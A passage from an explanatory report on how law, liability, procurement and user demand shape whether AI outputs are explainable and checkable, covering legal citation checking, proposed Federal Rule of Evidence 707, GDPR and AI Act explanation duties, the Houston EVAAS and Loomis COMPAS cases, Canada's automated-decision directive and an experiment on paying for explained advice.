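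Legal products often combine the two layers, as when a vendor buys a general model and adds its own collection, citator and links. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* (2026) uses the term "wrapper debate" for the resulting argument over what law firms are buying. If most of the benefit comes from the collection and the links, then lawyers who pay for checkable answers are paying mainly for what the vendor adds to the model.

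### What checking costs in a lawyer's time

The figures in this example are all assumptions. A memo with ten citations would take a lawyer five hours to research and write by hand. An AI system reduces the research and first draft to 30 minutes, but the lawyer then checks every citation. Finding a source takes three minutes without a link and half a minute with one. Reading the passage and confirming that it is still good law takes nine minutes either way. Each failed citation takes 25 minutes to replace. Three of the ten citations fail with an ordinary chatbot, and one fails with a tool that links to its sources.

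| Minutes spent on | By hand | Chatbot without links | Tool with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and first draft | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Finding the sources | included | 30 | 5 |
| Reading and checking status | included | 90 | 90 |
| Replacing failed citations | included | 75 | 25 |
| Total | 300 | 225 | 150 |

The linked tool saves 75 minutes compared with the chatbot, 50 from its lower error rate and 25 from the links. The links don't save more because most of the checking time goes to reading, which they don't shorten. Each failed citation adds 25 minutes, so a linked tool that failed on four citations in ten would take as long as a chatbot that failed on three, provided the lawyer caught every failure. On these assumptions, a lawyer could accept a legibility tax of ten percentage points without losing time, which is half the gap in the arithmetic experiment.

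A lawyer using the linked tool can save another two hours, worth $600 at $300 an hour, by skipping the checks altogether. A $3,000 penalty would deter this only if the chance of being caught were above 20%, whereas a $110,000 penalty would do so at about 0.5%. The lawyer also risks losing a client, a case or a licence. Still, with typical fines this low, it isn't surprising that some lawyers file without checking.

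Hourly billing can also weaken a law firm's reason to pay for quicker checking. *Formal Opinion 512* allows a lawyer who charges by the hour to bill only for time actually spent, including time spent reviewing the AI's work. The saving from quicker checking then goes to the client unless the firm uses the hours for something else. Firms that charge fixed fees have a stronger reason to pay for it.

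### Proposed Rule 707 and AI output as evidence

Legal citations are unusually easy to check because the sources are public and the other side wants to find mistakes. Courts face a harder problem when a party offers an AI system's conclusion as evidence, because the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine the system as they could a human expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a diagnostic program's report that a doctor missed a disease.

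The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Like an expert's opinion, the output would have to be based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case.

After a public comment period that ended in February 2026, the committee redrafted the rule in May but didn't recommend adopting it. The new text, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note suggests that judges also consider what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output.

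The note says courts should usually exclude output from a process that nobody can explain. But it also says an expert can describe how the developers trained the system and use validation studies to show that it makes few errors. Good test results could then take the place of an account of the individual answer, as with image-reading software in medicine. A developer would have reason to commission independent tests and keep better records, but not necessarily to build a simpler model.

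The redraft may never become law. The committee heard from technical experts on 15 October 2026, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rules project. Vendors now deciding what to build have much more reason to worry about Rule 11, which judges already enforce against their customers, than about the redraft.

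## European Union law: explanations, records and liability

Three European Union (EU) laws affect whether people can understand or check AI outputs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to information about automated decisions that seriously affect them. The AI Act of 2024 requires records, instructions and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from the maker of defective software. All three can apply to companies outside the EU that serve customers there. They put duties on the companies that build the models as well as those that use them, whereas most American lenders must give reasons only for their own refusals.

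### Explanations of automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In those cases, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

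The company that calculates a credit score often isn't the one that refuses the loan. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, for information. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. Those customers generally couldn't have explained the score, because they didn't have the necessary information.

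The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The ruling puts the duty on the agency that designs the model and can change it. But if bank staff really weigh the score against other evidence, the score no longer determines the outcome, and the agency may fall outside Article 22 and avoid the duty. Paying reviewers could be cheaper than redesigning a model, though probably not for a lender that handles thousands of small online applications a day.

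A second case settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. The agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK was also entitled to other information, including the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

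In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU put more weight on whether an ordinary person could understand the explanation. It held that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

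A company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a general rule denying access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

The word "actually" makes this a duty to give a faithful explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, the company must explain the difference. But the method the CJEU suggested, a counterfactual explanation, works with any model. An agency can rerun an unrestricted neural network with the applicant's income raised by €200 and accurately report whether the result changes, even if nobody understands how the network works.

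Many different changes might reverse a refusal, and the company can choose which ones to mention. Still, providing counterfactuals does not reduce a model's accuracy, so a company can probably comply with the GDPR without incurring the legibility tax. Fines for breaching these rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which gives companies a strong reason to provide explanations but not to change their models to do so.

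### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, along with many uses in hiring, education and public services. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Four of its articles are most relevant here.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically while it runs, so that people can later trace risks and monitor its operation. This is an audit trail.
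- Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and limitations. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable".
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and override it.
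- Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so a bank can't avoid it by adding a loan officer to the process. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

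Article 13 is the provision most likely to influence how developers design models, because a strict regulator could decide that deployers can't properly interpret the output of an unreadable model. But the article sets no minimum level of interpretability, and clear instructions with a reliable explanation tool might satisfy it. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a provider could cite this as a reason not to switch to a simpler model that performs worse.

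The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, giving developers more time to comply with the high-risk duties. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear whether Article 86 was also postponed, because it is in a separate chapter of the Act.

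### What one refused loan requires

Suppose Anna applies online for an €8,000 loan. A credit agency's unrestricted neural network gives her a score of 61, and the bank's software automatically refuses anyone below 65. The table assumes all the AI Act's duties apply.

| Rule | Who must act | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Agency, for Anna | A letter listing the data used and how they counted, and saying that she would have passed if her bank account had been three years old instead of one |
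| GDPR Article 22 | Agency and bank, for Anna | A lawful basis for the decision, and a procedure for a person to reconsider it |
| AI Act Article 12 | Agency | An automatic log with the time, model version and score |
| AI Act Article 13 | Agency, for the bank | Instructions that give test results and known weaknesses and explain what a score of 61 means |
| AI Act Article 14 | Agency and bank | A screen on which a trained loan officer can review and override the refusal |
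| AI Act Article 86 | Bank, for Anna | A letter explaining that the score decided the application and which elements mattered most, unless the GDPR already entitles her to this |

None of these rules requires the agency to use a less accurate model. It could keep the network and add letters, logs and a review procedure. The first letter has to be faithful. The last one presumably does too, since an explanation that got the main elements wrong would hardly be meaningful. But neither letter would let Anna or the loan officer work out whether she would have repaid. The agency might still prefer a simpler model because its explanations would cost less to produce and defend.

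### Why an unexplained product may cost more to defend

The revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help Anna, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It matters more to makers of medical software, vehicles and machinery. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

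The directive makes both easier to prove. Suppose a program recommends a dose of a blood thinner and the patient has a severe bleed. A claim might proceed as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets, and can require it in an understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the program was defective. It does the same if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This can include a failure to keep logs that the law requires.
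3. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, but shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court presumes that too.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer with an unreadable model may struggle at the last step. Evidence that the program is right 99% of the time doesn't show that it was right about this patient. If the output included working that a doctor could check, the manufacturer might show that the dose followed correctly from the patient's weight and kidney function. An independent doctor could also testify that the dose was appropriate, whatever model produced it. Both defences depend on someone being able to check the answer, so the directive may reward legibility more directly than the rules on explanation do. But clear working also helps the patient prove an error when the program was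 wrong.

As an invented example, suppose a product makes a million recommendations and attracts ten claims of €200,000 each. Its maker loses six because nobody can explain the product's outputs, but would otherwise have lost three. The three extra losses cost €600,000, or 60 cents per recommendation. If a correct recommendation is worth €10, avoiding that cost would make up for a legibility tax of six percentage points, but not for the 20 points in the arithmetic experiment.

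The AI Act's logging duty won't apply to most regulated products until August 2028, so for about 20 months after the Product Liability Directive takes effect, manufacturers may break no rule by failing to keep logs, unless other product law requires them. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

There is little public evidence that insurers charge more to cover AI systems that do not explain their outputs, although they would be expected to if liability made those systems more expensive. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered cover for AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out if an AI product performs worse than expected. Both companies assess how well a system performs, so they would most naturally base their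 prices on accuracy and stability. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which remove the risk from a policy whether or not the system explains its outputs. No insurer appears to have published a discount for explainable models.

### How a mandate could harm consumers

In theory, requiring explanations could hurt the people they are meant to help. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two companies that compete on price, quality and explanations. A customer's benefit from buying is

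V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|.

V is the basic value of the product, q is its quality and p is its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality (θ) and in which explanations suit them (x). The company's explanation method is e, so |x − e| measures how badly that method suits the customer, and t is how much a poor fit matters to the customer. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (no explanation) to 1 (full explanation). At 1, every customer gets a satisfactory explanation, so the method does not matter.

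Both θ and x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quality costs a company βq², while explanations are free. Mohammadi and colleagues also assume that explanations don't reduce quality, based on Rudin's argument against such a trade-off. Every customer buys from one of the two companies.

The government first sets ξ for both companies. They then choose quality, and finally price. The harmful case arises when the companies use opposite explanation methods (e = 0 and e = 1) and choose the same quality:

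1. A higher ξ makes the companies more alike, because the cost of choosing the less suitable method falls to t(1 − ξ).
2. Customers can switch more easily, so competition pushes each company's price down to t(1 − ξ).
3. Each company chooses quality 1/(12β), which costs it 1/(144β) whatever the level of explanation.
4. Each company gets half the customers and makes a profit of t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β). This becomes a loss once ξ exceeds 1 − 1/(72βt). The companies then leave the market and customers can't buy the product at all.

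With β and t both set to 1, the figures are:

| Required level of explanation | Price | Profit per company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.243 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.007 |

In this case customers benefit from a stricter mandate until the companies leave, because they get better explanations at lower prices. Without regulation, the companies would choose an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36βt), or about 0.97 in this example. The mandate does harm only above about 0.986. Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandates generally raise total welfare, but they object to requiring full explanations.

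The result assumes that companies earn their profits by explaining things differently from each other. That seems unlikely in lending. Few borrowers choose a bank for its explanation method, and most see an explanation only if the bank refuses them. Mohammadi and colleagues find that if customers care little about the fit (a low t), a mandate adds no welfare over an optional standard, because both companies would offer explanations anyway.

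The companies' exit is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At full explanation, one company could cut its quality to zero and sell cheaply to customers who don't mind. If its rival stayed at quality 1/(12β), it could charge 1/(36β), attract a third of the customers and make a profit of 1/(108β). Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar market, where one company offers high quality, the other offers low quality, and both make a profit at any level of explanation. They argue that this can't happen at full explanation when βt is above 4/9, but t disappears from the formula when ξ is 1, so it is unclear why its size should matter. They also report that no equilibrium exists under strict mandates when both companies use the same method, although the fit term is then the same for both and cancels out.

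Explanations don't reduce accuracy in this model, so it can't show whether a legibility tax would be bearable. The harm would come from lost profits even if the tax were zero.

### When a uniform rule removes the penalty

The opposite argument assumes that the tax is positive. Under Leike's exception for enforced standards, rivals cannot undercut a lender that gives up accuracy, because they must give it up too. Customers may still pay slightly more or be wrongly refused more often.

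This protection works only if every lender has to comply in the same costly way. Suppose one lender switches to a readable model that adds €10 to its losses per loan, while another keeps its best model and spends €0.50 per loan on counterfactual letters. If both comply, the first lender is €9.50 worse off per loan. The EU's rules apply to all lenders but leave the method open, so a lender that gives up accuracy still faces competition from those that don't. Requiring readable models would remove this disadvantage, but it would also impose the cost on lenders that could have given their customers adequate explanations for less.

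### What companies have changed

There is little evidence of how companies have responded. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, asked customers of 26 insurers in five European countries to request information about how the insurers set their premiums. The replies contained shortcomings and omissions. The study predates both CJEU rulings and examined what the insurers wrote rather than how they built their models. It shows that companies could treat the right as a matter of replying to requests. No survey seems to have asked a broad sample of companies whether they replaced a model because of the GDPR. It is too early to expect such evidence for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

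SCHUFA is the clearest case of a company changing its model. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, it planned to replace more than 50 scores with a single one so that people could trace how it worked. PwC Legal says SCHUFA went from about 250 data attributes to 12 factors, such as payment history and the age of credit accounts. BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, describes them as 12 of 250 possible criteria, so the old scores may not have used all 250 at once. The new score has a maximum of 999 points. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score, and that consumers can calculate it from their own data without statistical expertise.

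This goes well beyond a letter added to an existing model, and beyond what *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* seems to require. It is unclear how much the law contributed to it. The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022) reports that SCHUFA began a transparency campaign in October 2022, more than a year before the CJEU ruled against its position. BIIA credits SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, with making the company's procedures more transparent from shortly after she took office, and mentions repeated criticism from consumer advocates. But OQ had complained to the data protection authority in 2018, and her case reached the CJEU in October 2021, so SCHUFA knew about the legal risk before it launched the campaign. Public criticism and the prospect of losing in court probably both contributed.

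It is also unclear whether SCHUFA lost accuracy by making its score clearer (a legibility tax). SCHUFA attributes the clarity to having fewer scores and criteria, but in its explanation it does not compare how well the old and new scores predict missed payments. The earlier results from credit data suggest the loss could be small. Banks can also combine the score with their own records of a customer's income and payments, which might recover some of any lost accuracy.

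Some consumers still find the new score hard to understand. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analysed complaints made to advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others couldn't tell why their rating had fallen, or got only general replies when they asked SCHUFA. vzbv warns that the cases were selected because they were striking, so they can't show how common such problems are.

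In several complaints, people asked why moving house, changing bank or never having had a credit card should count against them. To answer that, they would need evidence that each criterion helps predict missed payments, which a formula they can work through doesn't provide. From November 2026, a new section of Germany's data protection act sets more specific requirements for the transparency of credit scores and the data they use. vzbv argues that lawmakers still need to decide how to ensure that the data and models are valid.

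## Government purchasing: contracts that ask for explanations and audit access

Governments regulate AI vendors but also buy from them, and a customer can ask for more than the law requires. *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, reports that agencies in all fifty American states use private vendors' tools to aid or replace officials' decisions. Unlike private companies, these agencies have a constitutional reason to want checkable output. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which normally includes a fair chance to dispute the grounds. In 2016 and 2017, courts in Wisconsin and Texas had to decide how this requirement applies when the grounds include a secret score.

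### Houston: a score no teacher could check

In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers partly on their students' test results. It licensed EVAAS from the software company SAS to compare the progress of each teacher's students with the state average. The software divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the figure might be off by chance, and used the result to place the teacher in one of five bands. With a standard error of 1.5, a shortfall of 3 points gives −2.00, which is "below" expected growth, while a shortfall of 3.02 points gives −2.01, which is "well below".

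Student results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left each year over three school years.

The teachers' union sued. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017) describes how little anyone outside SAS could verify. SAS withheld its code from both the district and the teachers, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Because the scores were calculated together, a teacher needed the data behind everyone's scores to check her own. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's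 score.

The judge relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court had overturned their dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. Houston's teachers were likewise entitled to check their scores for themselves.

This entitlement covered only whether SAS had followed its own method with the right data. A teacher who managed to rerun the calculation could check whether her score was computed correctly, but not whether it fairly measured her work. The teachers lost on that second point because the Constitution lets a government use an imprecise measure if there is some rational basis for it.

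The ruling allowed the due-process claim to continue but didn't order SAS to disclose anything. The judge wrote that the right remedy would be to overturn the district's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The two sides settled that October, Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The local union president said that no contractor of the district was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

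SAS doesn't seem to have changed the product. The district had ended its contract in 2016, before the ruling, so the ruling didn't cause SAS to lose that sale either. Citizen Portal's *SAS warns subcommittee state funding lapse would erase decade-plus of linked education* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a SAS director defended what appears to be a contract for the same product in Michigan. The article is an AI-written summary of a legislative hearing and may contain errors.

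### Wisconsin: a secret score with a warning attached

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court received a report on him that included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation.

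Loomis argued that he couldn't contest a score without knowing how Northpointe had weighed the factors behind it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected this because he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the entry recording 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The weights stayed so secret that the two sides disagreed in court about how the tool accounted for an offender's sex.

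The court limited how judges could use the scores instead of requiring disclosure. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Each report must also include written cautions that the vendor has withheld the weights, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders.

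A printed warning does not change a model's accuracy and costs the vendor almost nothing. Northpointe's successor, equivant, uses the case in its marketing, in a piece titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, as a ruling that affirms the use of its product. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) describes the tool as used in hundreds of jurisdictions, though its sources for that are from 2009 and 2019.

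The warnings might still make the score less valuable to the buyer if judges give it less weight. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a student thesis using Wisconsin data, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that risk levels may not correspond to sentence length. But the court had forbidden judges to use the score to set the severity of a sentence, so one would expect a loose connection even without the warnings.

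The two courts differed partly because the scores carried different weight. The Wisconsin trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, while Houston had made low scores a ground for dismissal. An agency can therefore keep using a secret score if officials treat it as one factor among several. European law leaves a similar gap when bank staff weigh a credit score against other evidence.

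A state that buys COMPAS can test it without seeing the weights, because the tool predicts reoffending, which can be observed later. New York did so and found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study found that the general score met the conventional standard, while the score for violence did not. Wisconsin hadn't yet completed a study of its own population. No later event shows how good a teacher was, so access to the calculation was much more important in Houston.

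### Canada: duties that rise with the stakes

Houston had no contractual right to inspect what it had bought, a right that Canada's federal government tries to secure in advance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, whether a department builds or buys it. Under the April 2023 version, a vendor of proprietary software must give the department every release. The government keeps the right to access and test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and can bring in outside reviewers. With such a clause, Houston could have hired an expert to rerun a disputed score without publishing SAS's code.

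Other duties depend on an impact level, which the department works out with a questionnaire. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.
2. It answers 41 questions about what it has done to reduce the risk, worth up to 77 points.
3. If it earns at least 80% of the second total, it takes 15% off its risk score.
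4. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the level.

| Level | Score | Final decision | Approval needed | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | May be automatic | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | May be automatic | None | Documentation |
| III | 51–75% | Made by a person | Deputy head of the department | Documentation and a course |
| IV | 76–100% | Made by a person | Treasury Board | Documentation and recurring courses |

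The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, where departments publish their assessments, lists the immigration department's system for sorting overseas temporary visa applications. Suppose a similar system gets 95 risk points (the scores here are invented), which is 56% of the maximum. That puts it in Level III, where a person must make the final decision on each application. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it moves to Level II, where the directive would allow fully automatic decisions.

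The duty to explain also depends on the level. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must give applicants a plain-language explanation with any refusal. Independent experts must review any system above Level I, and the department publishes their review or a summary of it.

The scoring gives departments little reason to choose a more explainable model. An algorithm's ability to explain its outputs is one topic in a group of nine questions that together are worth 15 points, or 9% of the maximum. In the visa example, the reduction for good risk management is worth 14.25 points, nearly as much as that whole group. A department can earn some of the risk-management points for audit trails and reasons produced by the system, but it can earn most of them through consultation, data checks and privacy work.

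One instruction could favour secretive vendors. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so on a question about risk, not knowing how a product works can make it look safer. Peer review might catch the problem, but the directive doesn't require it at Level I.

Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. In 2024, five years after the directive took effect, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* gave the total as 18. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August. Nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance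 on the Ground*. These totals are low for a government of Canada's size, but they don't give a compliance rate without a full count of the systems that departments use.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the Treasury Board amended the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required departments to test systems for accuracy as well as bias, and to record each time a person overrode a system. These override records would be the closest thing yet to a measured catch rate. The draft also kept the right to test proprietary software. However, in its May 2026 guidance, the Secretariat still tells departments to consider how licences and trade secrets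 might limit their access.

### Documents, tests and checkable answers

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, set terms for AI vendors in two memoranda. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, told agencies to write contracts that protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and let the agency monitor how well a system performs. It didn't cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

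M-26-04 followed in December 2025. It applied to large language models and carried out a presidential order against ideological bias in AI. At a minimum, agencies had to obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar description, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They could ask for more, including test results, where the use called for it. Large developers already publish most of the minimum, so this part of the memorandum adds little to their costs. The memorandum also called for models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Officials can use those acknowledgments to decide which answers to check, but they still need a way to check them.

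Britain also relies on documents. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in dealing with the public. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by that January.

| Buyer or rule | Documents | Testing | Output an official can check |
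|---|---|---|---|
| Houston and EVAAS | Overview of the method | None by the district or teachers | Not required |
| Wisconsin after Loomis | Inputs and written cautions | Possible against later offences | Not required |
| Canada's directive | Impact assessment and explanations | Right to access and test | Not required |
| US memoranda | Model card and user guidance | Monitoring, with test results on request | Not required |
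| UK records | Published description of the tool | Not part of the record | Not required |

The empty last column matters most where a rule relies on a person to make the final decision. A Canadian visa officer at Level III may overrule the software, but the directive doesn't entitle the officer to an output that shows when to overrule it. A right to test the software can help establish how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular applicant, and validation studies in medicine have the same limit.

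### How much a public buyer can move the market

Public agencies could in principle create a market for checkable systems. They make high-stakes decisions, they buy repeatedly, and a national government can put the same clause in every contract. A vendor that built a checkable model for one department could then offer it to banks and hospitals.

The objection is that governments mostly buy what is already on sale. Let g be the government's share of a vendor's revenue and x the share of its other revenue that the vendor would lose by selling everyone a more legible but less accurate model. The government would have to pay a premium m large enough that

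gm > (1 − g)x.

If government sales are 2% of revenue and the vendor would lose 5% of its other revenue, the premium would have to exceed 245%, so the government would pay about three and a half times the ordinary price. Paying for a separate version would be cheaper, since the vendor's other customers could then keep the more accurate model.

Federal agencies haven't been paying premiums for general-purpose models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their products for $1. The companies presumably wanted future business, which gives the government some influence, but an agency paying $1 can't demand a costly redesign. The Defense Department, by contrast, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI that July.

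The arithmetic is very different for COMPAS and EVAAS, which are sold mainly to public bodies. If government provides 95% of a vendor's revenue, a premium of 0.3% would cover the same 5% loss on its other sales, though the government would still be using the less accurate model for its own decisions. These buyers had the purchasing power to demand disclosure, at least together, but they signed separate contracts. A single school district or state could do little except stop buying or restrict how its staff used the scores.

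Vendors build separate versions when government customers want them. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 so that agencies could run its models in their own secure cloud systems. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies that it said it had built in response to their feedback. These models refuse less often when working with classified material. Government demand can therefore change a model as well as the product around it, but these agencies used it to get security and fewer refusals, not answers that are easier to check.

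## What users give up for an explanation in experiments

Even where laws and government contracts don't require checkable answers, developers might supply them because ordinary buyers want them. Most experiments on this demand ask people what they would prefer, and a few let people spend small sums in a game. Both differ from a purchase, in which a bank or hospital pays for a product and bears the consequences of its mistakes. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models and use tables of data or photographs instead.

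### Paying for advice in a lemonade game

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) let people pay for advice. They recruited 449 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to run an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days. Each game coin was worth two US cents. Every day the players saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number.

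The researchers randomly assigned the players to five groups, which received advice of the same quality with different wording. One group read only that the algorithm recommended, say, six cups. A second also read that the advice was based on several years of data from lemonade stands. A third read all of this and a mention of the player's own past sales and market demand. A fourth read the same text as the second, with the words "with 90 percent certainty" added to the sentence about the data. The fifth group believed that the advice came from a human expert.

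On the last day, players named the price they would pay for the advice. Those who had received no explanation offered 1.005 coins on average, while the three groups with explained AI advice offered an average of 1.774. Compared with unexplained advice, offers were significantly higher for the general explanation (p = 0.015) and for the one that stated the AI's certainty (p = 0.006). For the explanation that listed the inputs, the difference was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057). Explanations didn't significantly change the share of players who still wanted the advice once it had a price.

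The premium of 0.77 coins is about 1.5 cents, which few people would think hard about, but it's fairly large for the game. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one coin, so each cup too many or too few cost the player about half a coin. If the payment covered one day's advice, players valued the explanation about as much as avoiding an error of one and a half cups.

Players paid more for an explanation, though they didn't give up any accuracy to get it. They couldn't use the explanation to check the advice, since a mention of past data doesn't show whether six cups is the right number today. In the early rounds the explanation was also false, because Ben David and colleagues had set the advice to match the demand that was about to occur.

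The explanations also made players more forgiving. On the seventh day the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The share of players who followed the advice then fell by 41% in the group without an explanation, but by only 16% in the group that saw the inputs and 21% in the group that saw the stated certainty. Staying was sensible in the game, because the advice became accurate again. If a real product had got worse, the same sentence might keep customers who ought to leave. (All three researchers had ties to Intuit, which sells financial software and would benefit from knowing how to keep its customers.)

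### Accuracy that people say they would give up

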